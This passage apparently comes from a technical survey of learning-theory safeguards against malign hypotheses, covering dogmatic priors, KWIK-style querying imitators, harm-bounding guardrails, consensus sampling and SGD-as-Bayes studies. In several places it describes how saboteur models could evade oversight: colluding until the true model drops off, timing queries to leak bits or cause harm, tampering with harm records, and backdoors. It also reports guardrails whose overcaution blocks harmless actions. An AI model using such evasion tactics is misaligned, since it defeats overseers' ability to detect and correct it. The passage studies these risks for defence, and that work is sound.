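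2. Add a hypothesis that the world behaves just as the universal mixture predicts while the agent follows the routine, but that the first deviation leads to a reward of 0 forever.
3. Give this hypothesis a prior weight of 1/2 and multiply all the original weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number.

As long as the agent follows the routine, the threatening hypothesis and the original mixture make identical predictions, so their relative weights never change. With an ε of 0.01, the threat keeps 99 per cent of the posterior. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent then expects less than 0.01 from deviating, so it follows the routine for as long as it expects more than that from doing so. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI follows a routine that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

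A threat can work with much less weight. If the routine earns 0.5 and the best alternative would actually earn 0.9, the agent stays with the routine whenever the threat has more than 44 per cent of the posterior. For example, a hypothesis that a dam will collapse if anyone changes its gate schedule could keep a bad schedule in place indefinitely.

Under this prior, AIXI's estimate of the rewards from its own behaviour still converges to the truth. The dogmatic prior also isn't very unusual by the standard measure. With an ε of 0.01, programs written for the original universal prior become at most 7 bits longer, so a learner that only predicts deterministic data would make at most about 7 more errors. According to Leike and Hutter, an agent that cares only about the next reward would escape, because threats about the future can't deter it.

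The effect also occurs with priors other than the universal prior. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to sets of hypotheses that do not contain their own mixture, by pairing every environment with a copy that punishes deviation.

The usual remedy is more exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that methods such as Thompson sampling can alleviate the problem, since an agent that sometimes tries other actions can discover that the threat is empty. But the agent can't distinguish an empty threat from a real trap without testing it. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent, BayesExp, whose average reward approaches the best available in any computable world, but only by taking actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also satisfy the theorem by entering a trap, because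 every action is equally good once it is trapped, so whatever it does there counts as optimal.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A learner that only issues forecasts may still affect what happens. Suppose a service forecasts each week the probability that a town's petrol stations will run dry. If the forecast is above 50 per cent, drivers rush to fill their tanks, and the probability of a shortage is 95 per cent. Otherwise, it is 5 per cent. The service has two hypotheses, one in which the probability is always 95 per cent and one in which it is always 5 per cent.

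If the first hypothesis starts with 51 per cent of the weight, the mixture forecasts a shortage with probability 50.9 per cent, and the drivers rush to the pumps. Each shortage then multiplies the odds on that hypothesis by 19. There is about a 95 per cent chance that the service predicts shortages forever and is right almost every week. Its log loss exceeds that of the first hypothesis by at most 0.67 nats. If the first hypothesis had started with 49 per cent of the weight instead, the town would probably have had enough petrol.

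A malign hypothesis aimed at causing shortages would not need to make false forecasts here. All its forecasts come true once the service adopts them, so no later data count against it. The regret bound compares the service with its hypotheses only on the data that occurred, not on the data that would have occurred if the service had issued different forecasts.

### Experts in a world that reacts

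In *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, Poland and Hutter (2005) tried to extend expert advice to such worlds. They illustrate the difficulty with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous move. One expert always cooperates and the other always defects.

Suppose each player loses 0.3 when both cooperate and 0.7 when both defect, and a player who defects alone loses 0 while the other loses 1. In any single round, defecting always leads to a smaller loss, so a standard algorithm learns to defect and loses 0.7 a round. If it cooperated throughout, it would lose 0.3 a round. The advantage of cooperating appears only if the algorithm follows the cooperative expert for at least two rounds in a row, because the opponent needs one round to respond.

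The algorithm therefore gives the chosen expert control for longer and longer periods. It usually adds some random noise to the experts' scores and follows one with a good record, but sometimes it picks an expert at random to see how it does. Its average loss eventually falls to that of the best expert or lower, even with infinitely many experts and an opponent that reacts to everything the algorithm does.

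The guarantee takes effect extremely slowly. Turn t lasts for t^(1/16) rounds, rounded down, so every turn before turn 65,536 lasts only one round. The regret bound includes a term of order (1/w)^22, where w is an expert's weight. This term is about 4 million for two equally weighted experts and 10^66 for 1,000. Poland and Hutter say that the bounds seem irrelevant in practice except for small sets of experts. The algorithm also keeps testing bad experts. On turn 100 million, it still has a 1 per cent chance of handing control to a randomly chosen expert. Poland and Hutter consider this acceptable only if all the experts are fairly good to begin with.

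Traps defeat this algorithm as well. Poland and Hutter describe a world in which one curse sends the learner to hell and prayer keeps it in heaven. After a single curse, the expert that always prays is in hell too, so the learner has no regret relative to that expert's actual losses. In a milder version, a learner in hell at time t can return to heaven by praying t times in a row. The algorithm explores too often to do this and almost surely ends up in hell forever. The algorithm does learn to behave optimally if some expert can always bring the world back to its best state within a fixed number of steps.

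### Conditions that make errors affordable

A limit on mistakes protects against disaster if no small number of errors can cause one. With a prior weight of 2^−100 and immediate feedback, the limit is 100 mistakes, so a disaster that requires 101 wrong votes cannot happen. If each outcome becomes known 30 days late, the service can run 30 separate votes, each covering every thirtieth day, and the limit rises to 3,000 mistakes.

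Christiano generalises this idea in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. His formal version has two quantities. The stake ρ is the most that one decision can change the expected outcome, assuming that the system decides well from then on. The delay k is the number of rounds before the developers can retrain the system on the results of a decision. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what its developers want, to the order of

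ρ × k × √T

For 10,000 decisions with a stake of 1 and a delay of one round, the regret bound is 100, ignoring constant factors. With a delay of 30 rounds, it is 3,000. If a single decision can also do 1,000 times as much damage, the bound rises to 3 million, far more than the total stake of 10,000 without such a decision. A trap raises the bound in the same way, because the stake of a decision includes all its later consequences.

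Such a bound has been proved for stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, but only when the loss function is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. Neural networks' loss functions are not convex, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. He argues that a good alignment method must already make the desired model about as easy to find as a harmful one.

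A system can do harm even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. The situation can still deteriorate one step at a time if people can't understand what the AI is doing, because feedback helps only when the people giving it can recognise a bad decision.

The stakes don't have to be small if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Matolcsi's rule of thumb is that an agent can learn a set of possible worlds if no mistake made in a short time does too much damage in any of them. This holds for worlds with finitely many states where the agent can always get from any state to any other. A world where a town can be ruined and never rebuilt does not meet this condition.

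When catastrophes are possible, the learner needs another source of information about them. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* assumes that at least one option is completely safe and that the learner has estimates of how often to check for danger. These estimates must be high enough, but no more than a constant factor too high. Under these assumptions, the average regret goes to zero even against an adversary, and the learner explores in a shrinking share of rounds.

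*Learning with catastrophes* instead assumes a judge who can tell whether any given behaviour would be catastrophic. The problem is straightforward with unlimited access to this judge. A person can judge a weak system. A powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to people, so its judge would have to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the system itself.

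## Theorems for learners that can ask for help

A learner with access to a trusted source can query the source instead of giving a risky answer. The simplest rule is to answer only when all plausible hypotheses agree. If the true hypothesis is among them, every answer the learner gives is right, so a malign hypothesis can cause a query but not an error. In the earlier example, 100 saboteurs each erred on a different date, and a learner that took a vote could make 100 mistakes in a billion forecasts. Under the new rule, the learner makes 100 queries and no mistakes.

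### Knows what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework for this kind of learning, known as KWIK. It was designed for problems where the learner's actions affect which data it sees. A KWIK learner may say "I don't know" a limited number of times, but every answer it gives must be correct.

*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes the basic algorithm for a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one. The learner keeps every hypothesis that has never been wrong, answers when they all agree, and asks when they don't. Each query rules out at least one wrong hypothesis, so the learner makes at most N − 1 queries for N hypotheses. The main drawback is having to store the whole list, which can take exponential memory.

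Avoiding every mistake can require many queries. With 1,000 hypotheses, a majority vote makes at most 9 mistakes, while the KWIK algorithm makes none but may need 999 queries. If one mistake is allowed, 60 queries are enough. The learner follows the majority when at most 31 hypotheses disagree with it, and asks otherwise. Each query then removes at least 32 hypotheses, so there can be at most 30 queries before the mistake. The mistake leaves at most 31 hypotheses, for which the KWIK algorithm needs at most 30 more queries. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) gives an optimal algorithm for this trade-off that also works for infinite sets of hypotheses.

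*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the special case in which a wrong answer incurs infinite loss and a query incurs finite loss. Its own results are regret bounds, which hold even if no hypothesis is true.

### An imitator that underestimates

The KWIK algorithm eliminates a hypothesis after one wrong answer, which doesn't work if the hypotheses give probabilities. A forecaster who puts the chance of a flood at 5 per cent is not refuted by a flood. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda dealt with this case in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their learner imitates a person, the demonstrator, in a world that never resets. Its hypotheses are models of how the demonstrator chooses actions, and each round goes as follows:

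1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight.
2. Keep a hypothesis on the shortlist if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, take the lowest probability that any hypothesis on the shortlist gives it.
4. Choose an action with these probabilities. They may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose.

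Suppose the demonstrator is a duty officer who decides whether to sound the flood sirens. Two models on the shortlist give probabilities of 70 and 60 per cent that the officer would sound them. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it sounds the sirens 60 per cent of the time, stays silent 30 per cent of the time, and asks the officer the remaining 10 per cent. If the shortlist also includes a malign model that is certain the officer would stay silent, the lowest probability for sounding the sirens falls to 0. The imitator then asks 70 per cent of the time, but it still chooses silence on its own only 30 per cent of the time.

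While the true model is on the shortlist, the imitator's own probability of choosing any action is no higher than the demonstrator's. When the imitator asks for help, the demonstrator chooses the action, so asking with probability q adds q times the demonstrator's probability of that action. Each action is therefore at most 1 + q times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. This factor is at most 2 in any one round, but the factors multiply over time, so the guarantee depends on queries becoming rare.

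The paper proves that they do. If w is the prior weight of the true model and A the number of actions, the expected sum of the cubes of all the query probabilities is at most

s = (A/α³) × (24/w + 12)

The true model also stays on the shortlist forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. The main theorem combines these results. If an event within the first t rounds has probability p under the demonstrator, the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model is still on the shortlist is at most

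t²s / (ln(t²s/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/p)^(1/3)/3))³

This bound goes to zero as p does, although very slowly. Unlike a bound on total error, it applies to any event, including a disaster caused by a single well-timed action.

The constants are enormous. With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, s is 4.8 × 10^19, so the first bound would allow a query every day for about 10^17 years. Even for a single round, the main theorem gives a probability below 1 only if p is less than about 10^(−1,600,000). Because α must be smaller than w, the bounds grow at least as fast as 1/w⁴. The authors call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

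Their simulation went much better than the bounds suggest. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator had 531,441 models of the agent and an α of 10^−14, which makes s about 10^50. Over 32,768 rounds, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked the agent 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. In one case, the leading model gave a recommendation a probability of 22 per cent, but another model on the shortlist gave it 11 per cent, so the imitator used the lower figure.

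The theorems assume realizability, meaning that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly. The authors accept that this is infeasible in many settings. They also have no general advice on choosing α, which depends on the unknown w. The main theorem also requires the world to react the same way whether the person or the machine chose the action. This condition would fail if an officer's colleagues double-checked only the machine's decisions.

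### How many queries saboteurs can force

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked whether the number of queries had to depend so heavily on the prior. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, one of them true, and 1,000 decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all 999 false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, 998 of them recommend the right action and the remaining one predicts that it would be catastrophic. The learner can't tell which decision is the exception because the situation looks much the same each time, so it has to ask about all 1,000. In general, if w is the prior probability of the true hypothesis, the number of queries grows as 1/w, whereas the mistake bound for a vote grows only as log(1/w). Christiano expected w to be far too small for 1/w queries to be acceptable.

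Cohen agreed that the dependence could be no better than 1/w in the worst case and that the proved bound was worse, but called the example a preposterous picture of the real world. If the learner's first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses that start with more weight than the true one would fail to predict it. While this continues, the number of queries grows only logarithmically. The slow phase begins when the remaining competing hypotheses could all predict correctly and err only on purpose, and by then the true hypothesis has much more weight. Christiano replied that the theorem should include this argument if the method relies on it.

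Kosoy then sketched an algorithm that separates the two phases. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, that all malign hypotheses together have at most ε, and that any prediction made without the malign ones is safe. For simplicity, the hypotheses answer only 0 or 1 and are never uncertain. The algorithm has three rules:

1. Discard every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ, and any hypothesis that gives a wrong answer.
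2. Add up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that say 0, and of those that say 1.
3. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or the other is zero, give that answer. Otherwise, ask.

When the gap is larger than ε, removing all malign hypotheses could not change the winner, so they have no influence on the answer. When the gap is smaller, the two sides are nearly equal and the query removes about half of the remaining weight. After about log₂(1/ε) queries, only about ε is left. From then on, each query removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, which can happen about ε/δ times. The total is therefore roughly

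log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, this is 6.6 + 100, or about 107 queries, while the KWIK algorithm might need 9,999. The true hypothesis can have a tiny prior weight, as long as the malign ones do too. For example, if δ is 2^−1000 and ε is 100 times as large, the total is only about 1,093.

If ε/δ is 2^100, however, the learner may need about 10^30 queries, which would take 4 × 10^22 years at one per second. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that the ratio is at least this large, for the reasons given in the dispute over the universal prior. He agreed that Kosoy's algorithm settles the question for deterministic demonstrators. For demonstrators who act partly at random, he expected about (ε/δ)² queries, because a malign hypothesis could then go undetected by shifting probabilities only slightly. In the example above, that would be 10,000 queries instead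 of 100. Kosoy also pointed out a gap in the safety assumption. A sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

Cohen doubted that malign hypotheses would ever use up the queries. A malign hypothesis whose error triggers a query is eliminated and gains nothing, so each would rather let the others err first. Hubinger suggested that they could instead cooperate, all copying the true hypothesis until it dropped off the shortlist and then erring together. Cohen answered that a low enough α prevents this, since the true hypothesis then probably never drops off. Another reader noted that some malign hypotheses might sacrifice themselves if their goals were partly aligned with each other's, because they would prefer a takeover by another one to no takeover.

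### Objections to the consensus rule

Demski raised five objections to rules of this kind in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. The mildest is that they take too much computation to run. If a developer trains 100 neural networks and acts only when they agree, the system needs 100 times as much computation as one network. The number needed depends on how often training produces a safe network. If each network has a 10 per cent chance of being safe, 44 are enough to be 99 per cent sure that at least one is, but if the chance is 0.01 per cent, it takes about 46,000. Cohen replied that any search for a good hypothesis already considers many others, so the learner only has to keep the runners-up. But the usual way of training a neural network adjusts a single network step by step rather than comparing many. Demski expects earlier versions of that network to be poor runners-up, because they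 are worse at the task and probably already contain the beginnings of any malign structure in the final one.

The figure of 44 also assumes that each network has an independent chance of being safe. Demski thinks this is probably far from true, because a training method that produces one unsafe network may well produce unsafe networks every time. Cohen answered that a search able to find general intelligence has to cover diverse hypotheses anyway, and that training from a huge number of different starting points would not help much.

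Demski's third objection is that the rule needs an especially strong form of realizability. A safe hypothesis has to be on the shortlist and stay there, so the malign ones must never predict too much better than it does. In Demski's example, a system learns to imitate Sally, who has strong opinions about flowers, butter and many other things. One safe hypothesis happens to be right about flowers, and a malign one about butter. If butter then becomes a major part of Sally's life, the safe hypothesis may drop off the shortlist before it can catch up. Demski conservatively estimates that including an exact copy of one person's brain would take 10^100 hypotheses.

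Cohen responded that luck should favour malign and safe hypotheses equally. For each malign hypothesis that takes the butter into account, there should be a safe one that does too, so the relative weight of the two kinds is still what matters. Demski was not convinced that this works when no hypothesis is exactly right, because the safe hypotheses could then fall behind the malign ones without limit.

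Demski's most serious objection is that malign hypotheses still control when the system asks for help. One might make a self-driving car ask in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre, or at a moment when the question itself affects the world in a way that serves the hypothesis's goal. Cohen replied that an imitator does whatever the person would do if called. If the person would crash when called at the last second, a correct imitation would crash too, so the malign hypothesis gains nothing. The designers could instead warn the driver a few seconds before a possible query and train the system on how a prepared driver acts.

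The timing of a query could also carry a message. Over about a million rounds, one query can convey 20 bits this way, and the learner then eliminates the hypothesis that triggered it. Cohen doubts that anyone could cause a disaster with 20 bits and suggests adding random queries to obscure the signal. Demski assumes that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any such channel.

Finally, the system may never stop asking for help. As in the busy beaver argument from the previous section, a short program can agree with the true one for an uncomputably long time before it differs. Developers therefore can't keep the system in a safe training environment until it has finished asking, and a person has to remain available for as long as it runs. Cohen considers this a small burden, because one person can serve many copies of the system.

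### Bounding the probability of harm

The shortlist can also supervise a separate AI system. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the shortlisted hypotheses to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows who. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous fails if that person is in the minority. If the committee instead uses the highest estimate of danger from any member, it never underestimates the risk.

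Their main theorem uses the same shortlist as the imitator. If w is the prior weight of the true theory and α is smaller than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm from an action is at most the highest estimate on the shortlist. This bound holds for all actions and rounds at once, so a saboteur can't wait for a round when it fails. A second result, for independent data from a fixed source, doesn't require knowing w. It uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and estimated harm, but the guarantee starts only after an unspecified finite number of observations.

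A theory with a tiny share of the posterior can therefore block a harmless action. The previous section's untested warning about the dam's gate schedule would be enough to block one if it stayed on the shortlist. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem.

They tested the method on an agent that repeatedly chose one of ten actions, for up to 25 rounds. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that killed the agent. The agent had 1,024 theories about which features of an action increased the reward, and a guardrail rejected any action whose estimated chance of an explosion was too high. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died early. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged all the theories. Each theory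 started with a weight of 1/1,024, so even a 90 per cent guarantee would have required an α below 0.0001.

Even a guardrail with access to the true theory let the agent die fairly often when it allowed a 10 per cent chance of harm per action. An agent that took that risk in all 25 rounds would have a 93 per cent chance of dying.

The guarantee also depends on accurate records of harm. If someone could tamper with them, a theory that predicts recorded harm would outperform one that predicts actual harm, and the system would learn to ignore harm that left no record. But the two theories make identical predictions until the first case of tampering, so neither gains posterior weight relative to the other before then. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the system could still recognise that first case as harmful and avoid it.

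### A mentor instead of a prior

Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference because it is hard to compute in complex environments. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of all payoffs, which is its chance of surviving the whole period. Low average regret does not ensure a high chance of survival. An agent with a payoff of 0.9999 in each of 10,000 rounds loses 0.0001 per round compared with a perfect mentor, but its chance of surviving all of them is 37 per cent.

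The agent never sees the payoffs. It can only ask the mentor what to do in the current situation, and it assumes that what the mentor did in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. More precisely, using the mentor's action from a situation at distance d lowers the payoff by at most L × d. This assumption is called local generalization.

Even with this assumption, they proved that asking for help is not enough in general. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help goes to zero, there are environments where the mentor always survives and the agent almost certainly doesn't. For example, suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, but knowing which one doesn't help in the other sections. With L = 1, the wrong action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000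 times on average. If the agent asks for help 1,000 times in a million rounds, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and it guesses wrong about half the time there. That adds up to about 450,000 mistakes and a one in 77,000 chance of survival.

This construction needs mentors whose behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. The agent can succeed if it knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where catastrophes are impossible. The algorithm runs Hedge on these policies and sometimes asks the mentor at random to update their weights. It also asks whenever the chosen policy recommends an action that the mentor has not taken in any sufficiently similar situation. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, while the second kind of query keeps each mistake cheap. If n is the number of features that describe a situation and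 T the number of rounds, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

regret ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1)), number of queries ≈ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The regret is the difference between the mentor's and the agent's chances of surviving the whole period, and it goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows. With one feature and 10,000 rounds, the formulas give a regret of 0.05 and about 2,150 queries. That regret corresponds to about 22 mistakes that each lower the payoff by 0.002. With ten features, the formulas give a regret of 0.65 and about 8,000 queries, and halving that regret would take two million times as many rounds.

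A malign policy can gain weight in Hedge here too, but it can take only actions that the mentor has taken in similar situations. Local generalization then limits the harm from a well-timed error. This assumption fails if a tiny difference between two situations can make a safe action fatal. Plaut and colleagues showed that in the extreme case, where any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal, no algorithm can do well with few queries, even for some simple classes of policies. Their theorem also doesn't cover agents whose actions permanently change the situations they will face. They leave open whether an agent with only one attempt can achieve low regret with few queries in such a world.

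### Agreement between models

The imitator, Kosoy's algorithm and the bounds on harm all need a true hypothesis, and the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues needs a mentor whose policy belongs to a known class. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, need only some safe models among several, without knowing which ones. Their system does not learn, and when it finds no agreement, it abstains. It takes k models, a number s of them that the developer believes to be safe, and a limit of R attempts. Each attempt has three steps:

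1. Pick a model at random and let it generate an output.
2. Work out the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If they assign probabilities of 2, 2.5 and 3 per cent to an output, the system accepts it with a probability of 90 per cent. If they assign 2, 3 and 70 per cent, the third model is probably promoting the output, and the system accepts it with a probability of only 10 per cent.

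Kalai and colleagues proved that the system's probability of producing an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest of its k models. This holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", so no one has to specify a definition. It also holds if the other k − s models are adversarial and cooperate with each other. For example, if two safe models each produce an unsafe output one time in a million, a system with R = 44 does so at most 44 times in a million.

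The system also has to answer often enough to be useful. This depends on the overlap between the safe models, found by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives each possible output and adding these up. For the two models of the duty officer, who sounds the sirens with a probability of 70 or 60 per cent, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.3, or 0.9. If a majority of the models are safe, the probability of abstaining is at most

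(1 − overlap/s)^R

With s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2, the bound on the abstention rate is 0.9^R, or about 1 per cent for R = 44. The adversarial minority cannot push the rate above this bound, which partly answers Demski's worry about malign control of queries. The minority can still influence each output, but Kalai and colleagues limit this influence to log₂(R + 1) bits, or 5.5 bits here. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so information can leak gradually over many prompts.

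One experiment tested consensus sampling on hidden messages in images, which even careful inspection may miss. Two sources generated ordinary images from 30 prompts, and a third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each of its images. Choosing a source at random would return an image with a hidden message a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials, and its abstention rate fell from 37 per cent with one attempt to zero with four. The test was easy because the third source gave its own images a probability of 1, and the ordinary sources would almost never have produced them.

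The method protects better against backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) than against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models, while some jailbreaks already work on many models at once.

Kalai and colleagues call the need for overlap a crucial limitation. Two safe models overlap a lot if they usually agree on whether to sound the sirens. But if they write a long report on the flood, they may choose such different words that the system almost always abstains.

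## Measurements of how neural networks weigh hypotheses

The theorems so far concern learners that keep a list of hypotheses and reweight it after every observation. Neural networks instead learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD starts with random values for the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and at each step changes them slightly to reduce the error on a small batch of data. It ends with one setting of the parameters, although a large network usually has many others that fit the same data.

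The protection such a network offers depends on how training picks that setting. Training might find the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight, as MAP prediction does, or something closer to a random draw from the posterior. The table compares both with a mixture, using the earlier example in which the honest forecasters forecast 60 per cent on the day of a flood and a saboteur forecasts 0.

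| Saboteur's posterior weight | Mixture | MAP prediction | One random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | Sirens sound | Sirens sound | Silent with probability 20 per cent |
| 60 per cent | Sirens sound | Silent | Silent with probability 60 per cent |
| 90 per cent | Silent | Silent | Silent with probability 90 per cent |

A random draw is riskier than a mixture when the saboteur has little weight, because the whole decision then rests on one hypothesis.

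### Regret bounds for gradient descent

The regret bound for gradient descent requires convex losses, which deep networks lack. When losses are convex, the allowed parameter settings lie within a distance D of each other, and no gradient is longer than G, a suitable step size keeps regret over T rounds below DG√T. For one parameter between −1 and 1 and slopes of at most 3, the bound is 600 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.06 per round.

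Developers also rarely use plain gradient descent. The most popular method is Adam, which averages recent gradients and divides each step by their recent size. The 2015 paper that introduced Adam mistakenly claimed that its average regret shrinks to zero, and a 2018 paper found counterexamples for many settings. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) proved that for every fixed setting of Adam's two memory parameters, average regret can stay above zero forever, even on straight-line losses. It also extends the result to variants such as AdamW and Muon.

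In their example, the slope of the loss is 2 + δ in one round and −1 in each of the next two, and the pattern repeats. The three slopes add up to δ, so the best fixed choice is −1. Without memory, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, which makes all its steps equally long. In every three rounds it takes one step towards −1 and two towards 1, so it ends up at 1. Its average regret is 2δ/3 a round, or 0.67 for δ = 1.

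The failure is much milder with the settings that developers use. For GPT-3's memory parameters, 0.9 and 0.95, δ can be at most about 0.0027 under Heilman and Mohanty's formulas, which gives an average regret of 0.0018. The bound for plain gradient descent falls below that average only after about 11 million rounds. A variant called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest running average of squared gradients so far, has a √T bound under some conditions, but Adam remains more widely used.

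### Converting low regret into small gradients

There is an indirect way to apply regret bounds to deep networks. Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona (2023), in *Optimal Stochastic Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization through Online-to-Non-convex Conversion*, let an online learner choose each change to the parameters:

1. The learner proposes a step, and training takes it.
2. Training measures the gradient at a random point between the old and new parameters.
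3. The learner's loss is the product of this gradient and the step, which on average equals the change in the network's training loss.

The conversion compares the learner with a second learner that, in each block of rounds, always steps directly against the block's average gradient. If the gradients were large, the second learner would reduce the training loss a lot, and a learner with low regret would do nearly as well. The training loss can't fall forever, so the gradients must eventually be small on average.

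The result is a near-stationary point, meaning that the average gradient over a small neighbourhood around it is close to zero. If the average gradient can be at most ε in size and the neighbourhood has radius δ, the method of Cutkosky and colleagues needs about 1/(ε³δ) gradient measurements, compared with 1/(ε⁴δ) for the best earlier method. With both set to 0.1, that is 10,000 measurements instead of 100,000, ignoring constants. The theorem covers networks whose loss has sharp corners, which is true of many standard designs.

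Later papers apply the same idea to optimizers that developers use. *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) bounds Adam's discounted regret, in which older losses count less, and converts this bound into a guarantee of convergence to near-stationary points. *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction* (2026) does this for a flexible range of Adam's memory parameters, and *Muon with Finite Newton-Schulz* (2026) uses a discounted conversion for Muon. Adam can therefore have a guarantee for non-convex problems even though its ordinary regret is high on some convex ones.

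Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Optimizing the Preconditioner*, showed that ordinary regret is enough to bound the average squared gradient if the online learner chooses how to rescale the gradient instead of the step itself. Their bound has explicit constants. If the smoothness of the loss, the noise in the gradients and the gap between the starting and lowest possible loss all equal 1, the squared gradient is at most 2 at the start. Its average is at most about 1.02 over 10,000 steps and 0.10 over a million, plus a term for the learner's regret in each case.

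Regret in all these theorems compares one way of changing the parameters with another, not the finished network with the best network, so the ln(1/w) bound that protects an honest minority doesn't carry over. A network that warns of every flood and one that gives no warning on a chosen day can both be stationary points. Hu and Simchi-Levi state that global optimality is not the appropriate criterion for such problems, and Heilman and Mohanty cite proofs that, even in shallow networks, SGD and Adam can fail with high probability to reach the global optimum.

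### Training as a draw from the posterior

Researchers also study how often training produces each possible network. They compare training with a Bayesian method called Guess and Check, which draws random parameters until a setting fits the training data. The result is one draw from a posterior whose prior is the distribution of random initial parameters. According to the volume hypothesis, such draws generalise well because networks that generalise well take up far more of the parameter space than those that don't.

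Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the distribution of labellings that training produces with the Bayesian posterior. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images, and recorded how it labelled 100 test images. They repeated this a million times from different random starts. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million labellings from a Gaussian process, which closely approximates a very wide network with random parameters.

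About 10^30 labellings of the test images were possible, but a few tens of them made up 90 per cent of the results from either SGD or posterior sampling. The average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the posterior. The frequencies of the common labellings typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The neural tangent kernel, a standard approximation of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks, predicted SGD's results less well. The labellings it found covered 65.8 per cent of SGD's results, compared with 97.7 per cent for the posterior draws. Optimiser and posterior also agreed well for several variants of SGD, including Adam, and for networks that classified clothing, film reviews and radar data.

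Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser". Their results are good evidence about average performance, but much weaker evidence about saboteurs. A tenfold difference in probability is 3.3 bits, and a saboteur in the earlier flood example needed an advantage of only 2.3 bits to silence the sirens. About 23,000 of the million trained networks produced labellings that never appeared among the million posterior draws. Two networks also count as the same in the experiment if they agree on 100 ordinary images, even if they differ on other inputs.

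Later experiments disagreed about whether Guess and Check generalises as well as gradient descent, especially in wide networks. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, settled the question for a simplified model. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple underlying structure from a few weighted sums of its entries, using a product of matrices as the network. They proved two results about Guess and Check:

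- **Width.** For several common types of network, its results get worse as the layers get wider, until they are no better than those of a random network that has seen no data.
- **Depth.** For purely linear networks with normalised random parameters, its results improve as layers are added, until they are perfect.

Gradient descent did well throughout the experiments, so it can't be sampling from this posterior in the wide case. Its departure from Bayes' rule there is an improvement.

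### The size of the target

Nobody can train a million copies of a language model and count the results. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) therefore estimate how much of the parameter space behaves like one particular trained network. They start at its parameters, move outwards in random directions, and record how far they can go before the outputs change noticeably. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate that random initial parameters have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in this region. A hypothesis with that probability under the universal prior would have a description about 1.2 billion bits long, or about 39 bits for each parameter.

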